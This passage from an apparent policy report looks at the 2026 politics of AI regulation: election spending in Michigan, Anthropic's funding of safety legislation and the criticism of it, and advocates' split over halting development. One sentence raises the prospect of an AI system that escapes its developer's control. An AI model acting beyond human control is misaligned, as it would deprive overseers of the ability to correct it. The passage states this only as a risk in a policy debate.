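Federal filings should show who funded these advertisements and whether the spender is the coalition that launched in March. In Michigan, the money supported Mike Rogers against Abdul El-Sayed, one of the strongest supporters of limits on advanced AI, who had called for a ban on superintelligence. If the coalition was the spender, AI safety advocates had a different problem, because their ally on children's chatbots was helping to defeat El-Sayed.

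### Anthropic as an ally

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and funds campaigns for stronger rules that it would have to follow itself. It brings a coalition money and technical knowledge, and legislators may find a safety rule easier to defend when a company subject to it says it is workable. Anthropic's donations also partly offset the industry's early fundraising advantage.

Critics say Anthropic is paying to shape its own regulation. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White says the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The Dossier claims that HB 286 served Anthropic's competitive interests, but this is unconvincing because the bill's main duties would have covered Anthropic and exempted its smaller rivals. A more serious worry is that Anthropic will support only rules it can easily meet. It won several changes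 to SB 1047 without firmly endorsing the bill.

An endorsement from Anthropic is therefore most informative when a bill would constrain the company, for example by letting an outside auditor challenge its decision to release a model. Some Anthropic employees gave to groups supporting Bores, as did staff at OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side. Curi points out that researchers' political priorities sometimes differ from their employers', so counting every gift from an Anthropic employee as company money would be misleading.

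Anthropic's support also complicates the populists' message. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic", but Public First depends heavily on it. A candidate who promises to refuse all AI money would have to turn down help from people who want the same audit law.

### The strategic dispute of November 2026

Hiscott and Hendrycks reported on November 10 that AI safety advocates were arguing over how to reduce the danger. Some want to persuade developers to stop making their systems more capable. Others want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead.

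The case for stopping is that even a careful company may build something it can't control, and each advance pushes its rivals to hurry. The case for helping a responsible leader is that others may continue anyway, so the most capable system should belong to people who take precautions. That second argument holds only if outsiders correctly judge which company is responsible and the company stays responsible when caution becomes expensive.

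Advocates who want a responsible company to lead AI development can accept Anthropic's money fairly comfortably. Those who want all developers to stop see Anthropic as part of the problem, even when it funds useful campaigns. The two groups can work together on audits and incident reports. They are more likely to split over a bill that would halt development, especially if it stopped Anthropic while a less careful competitor continued abroad.
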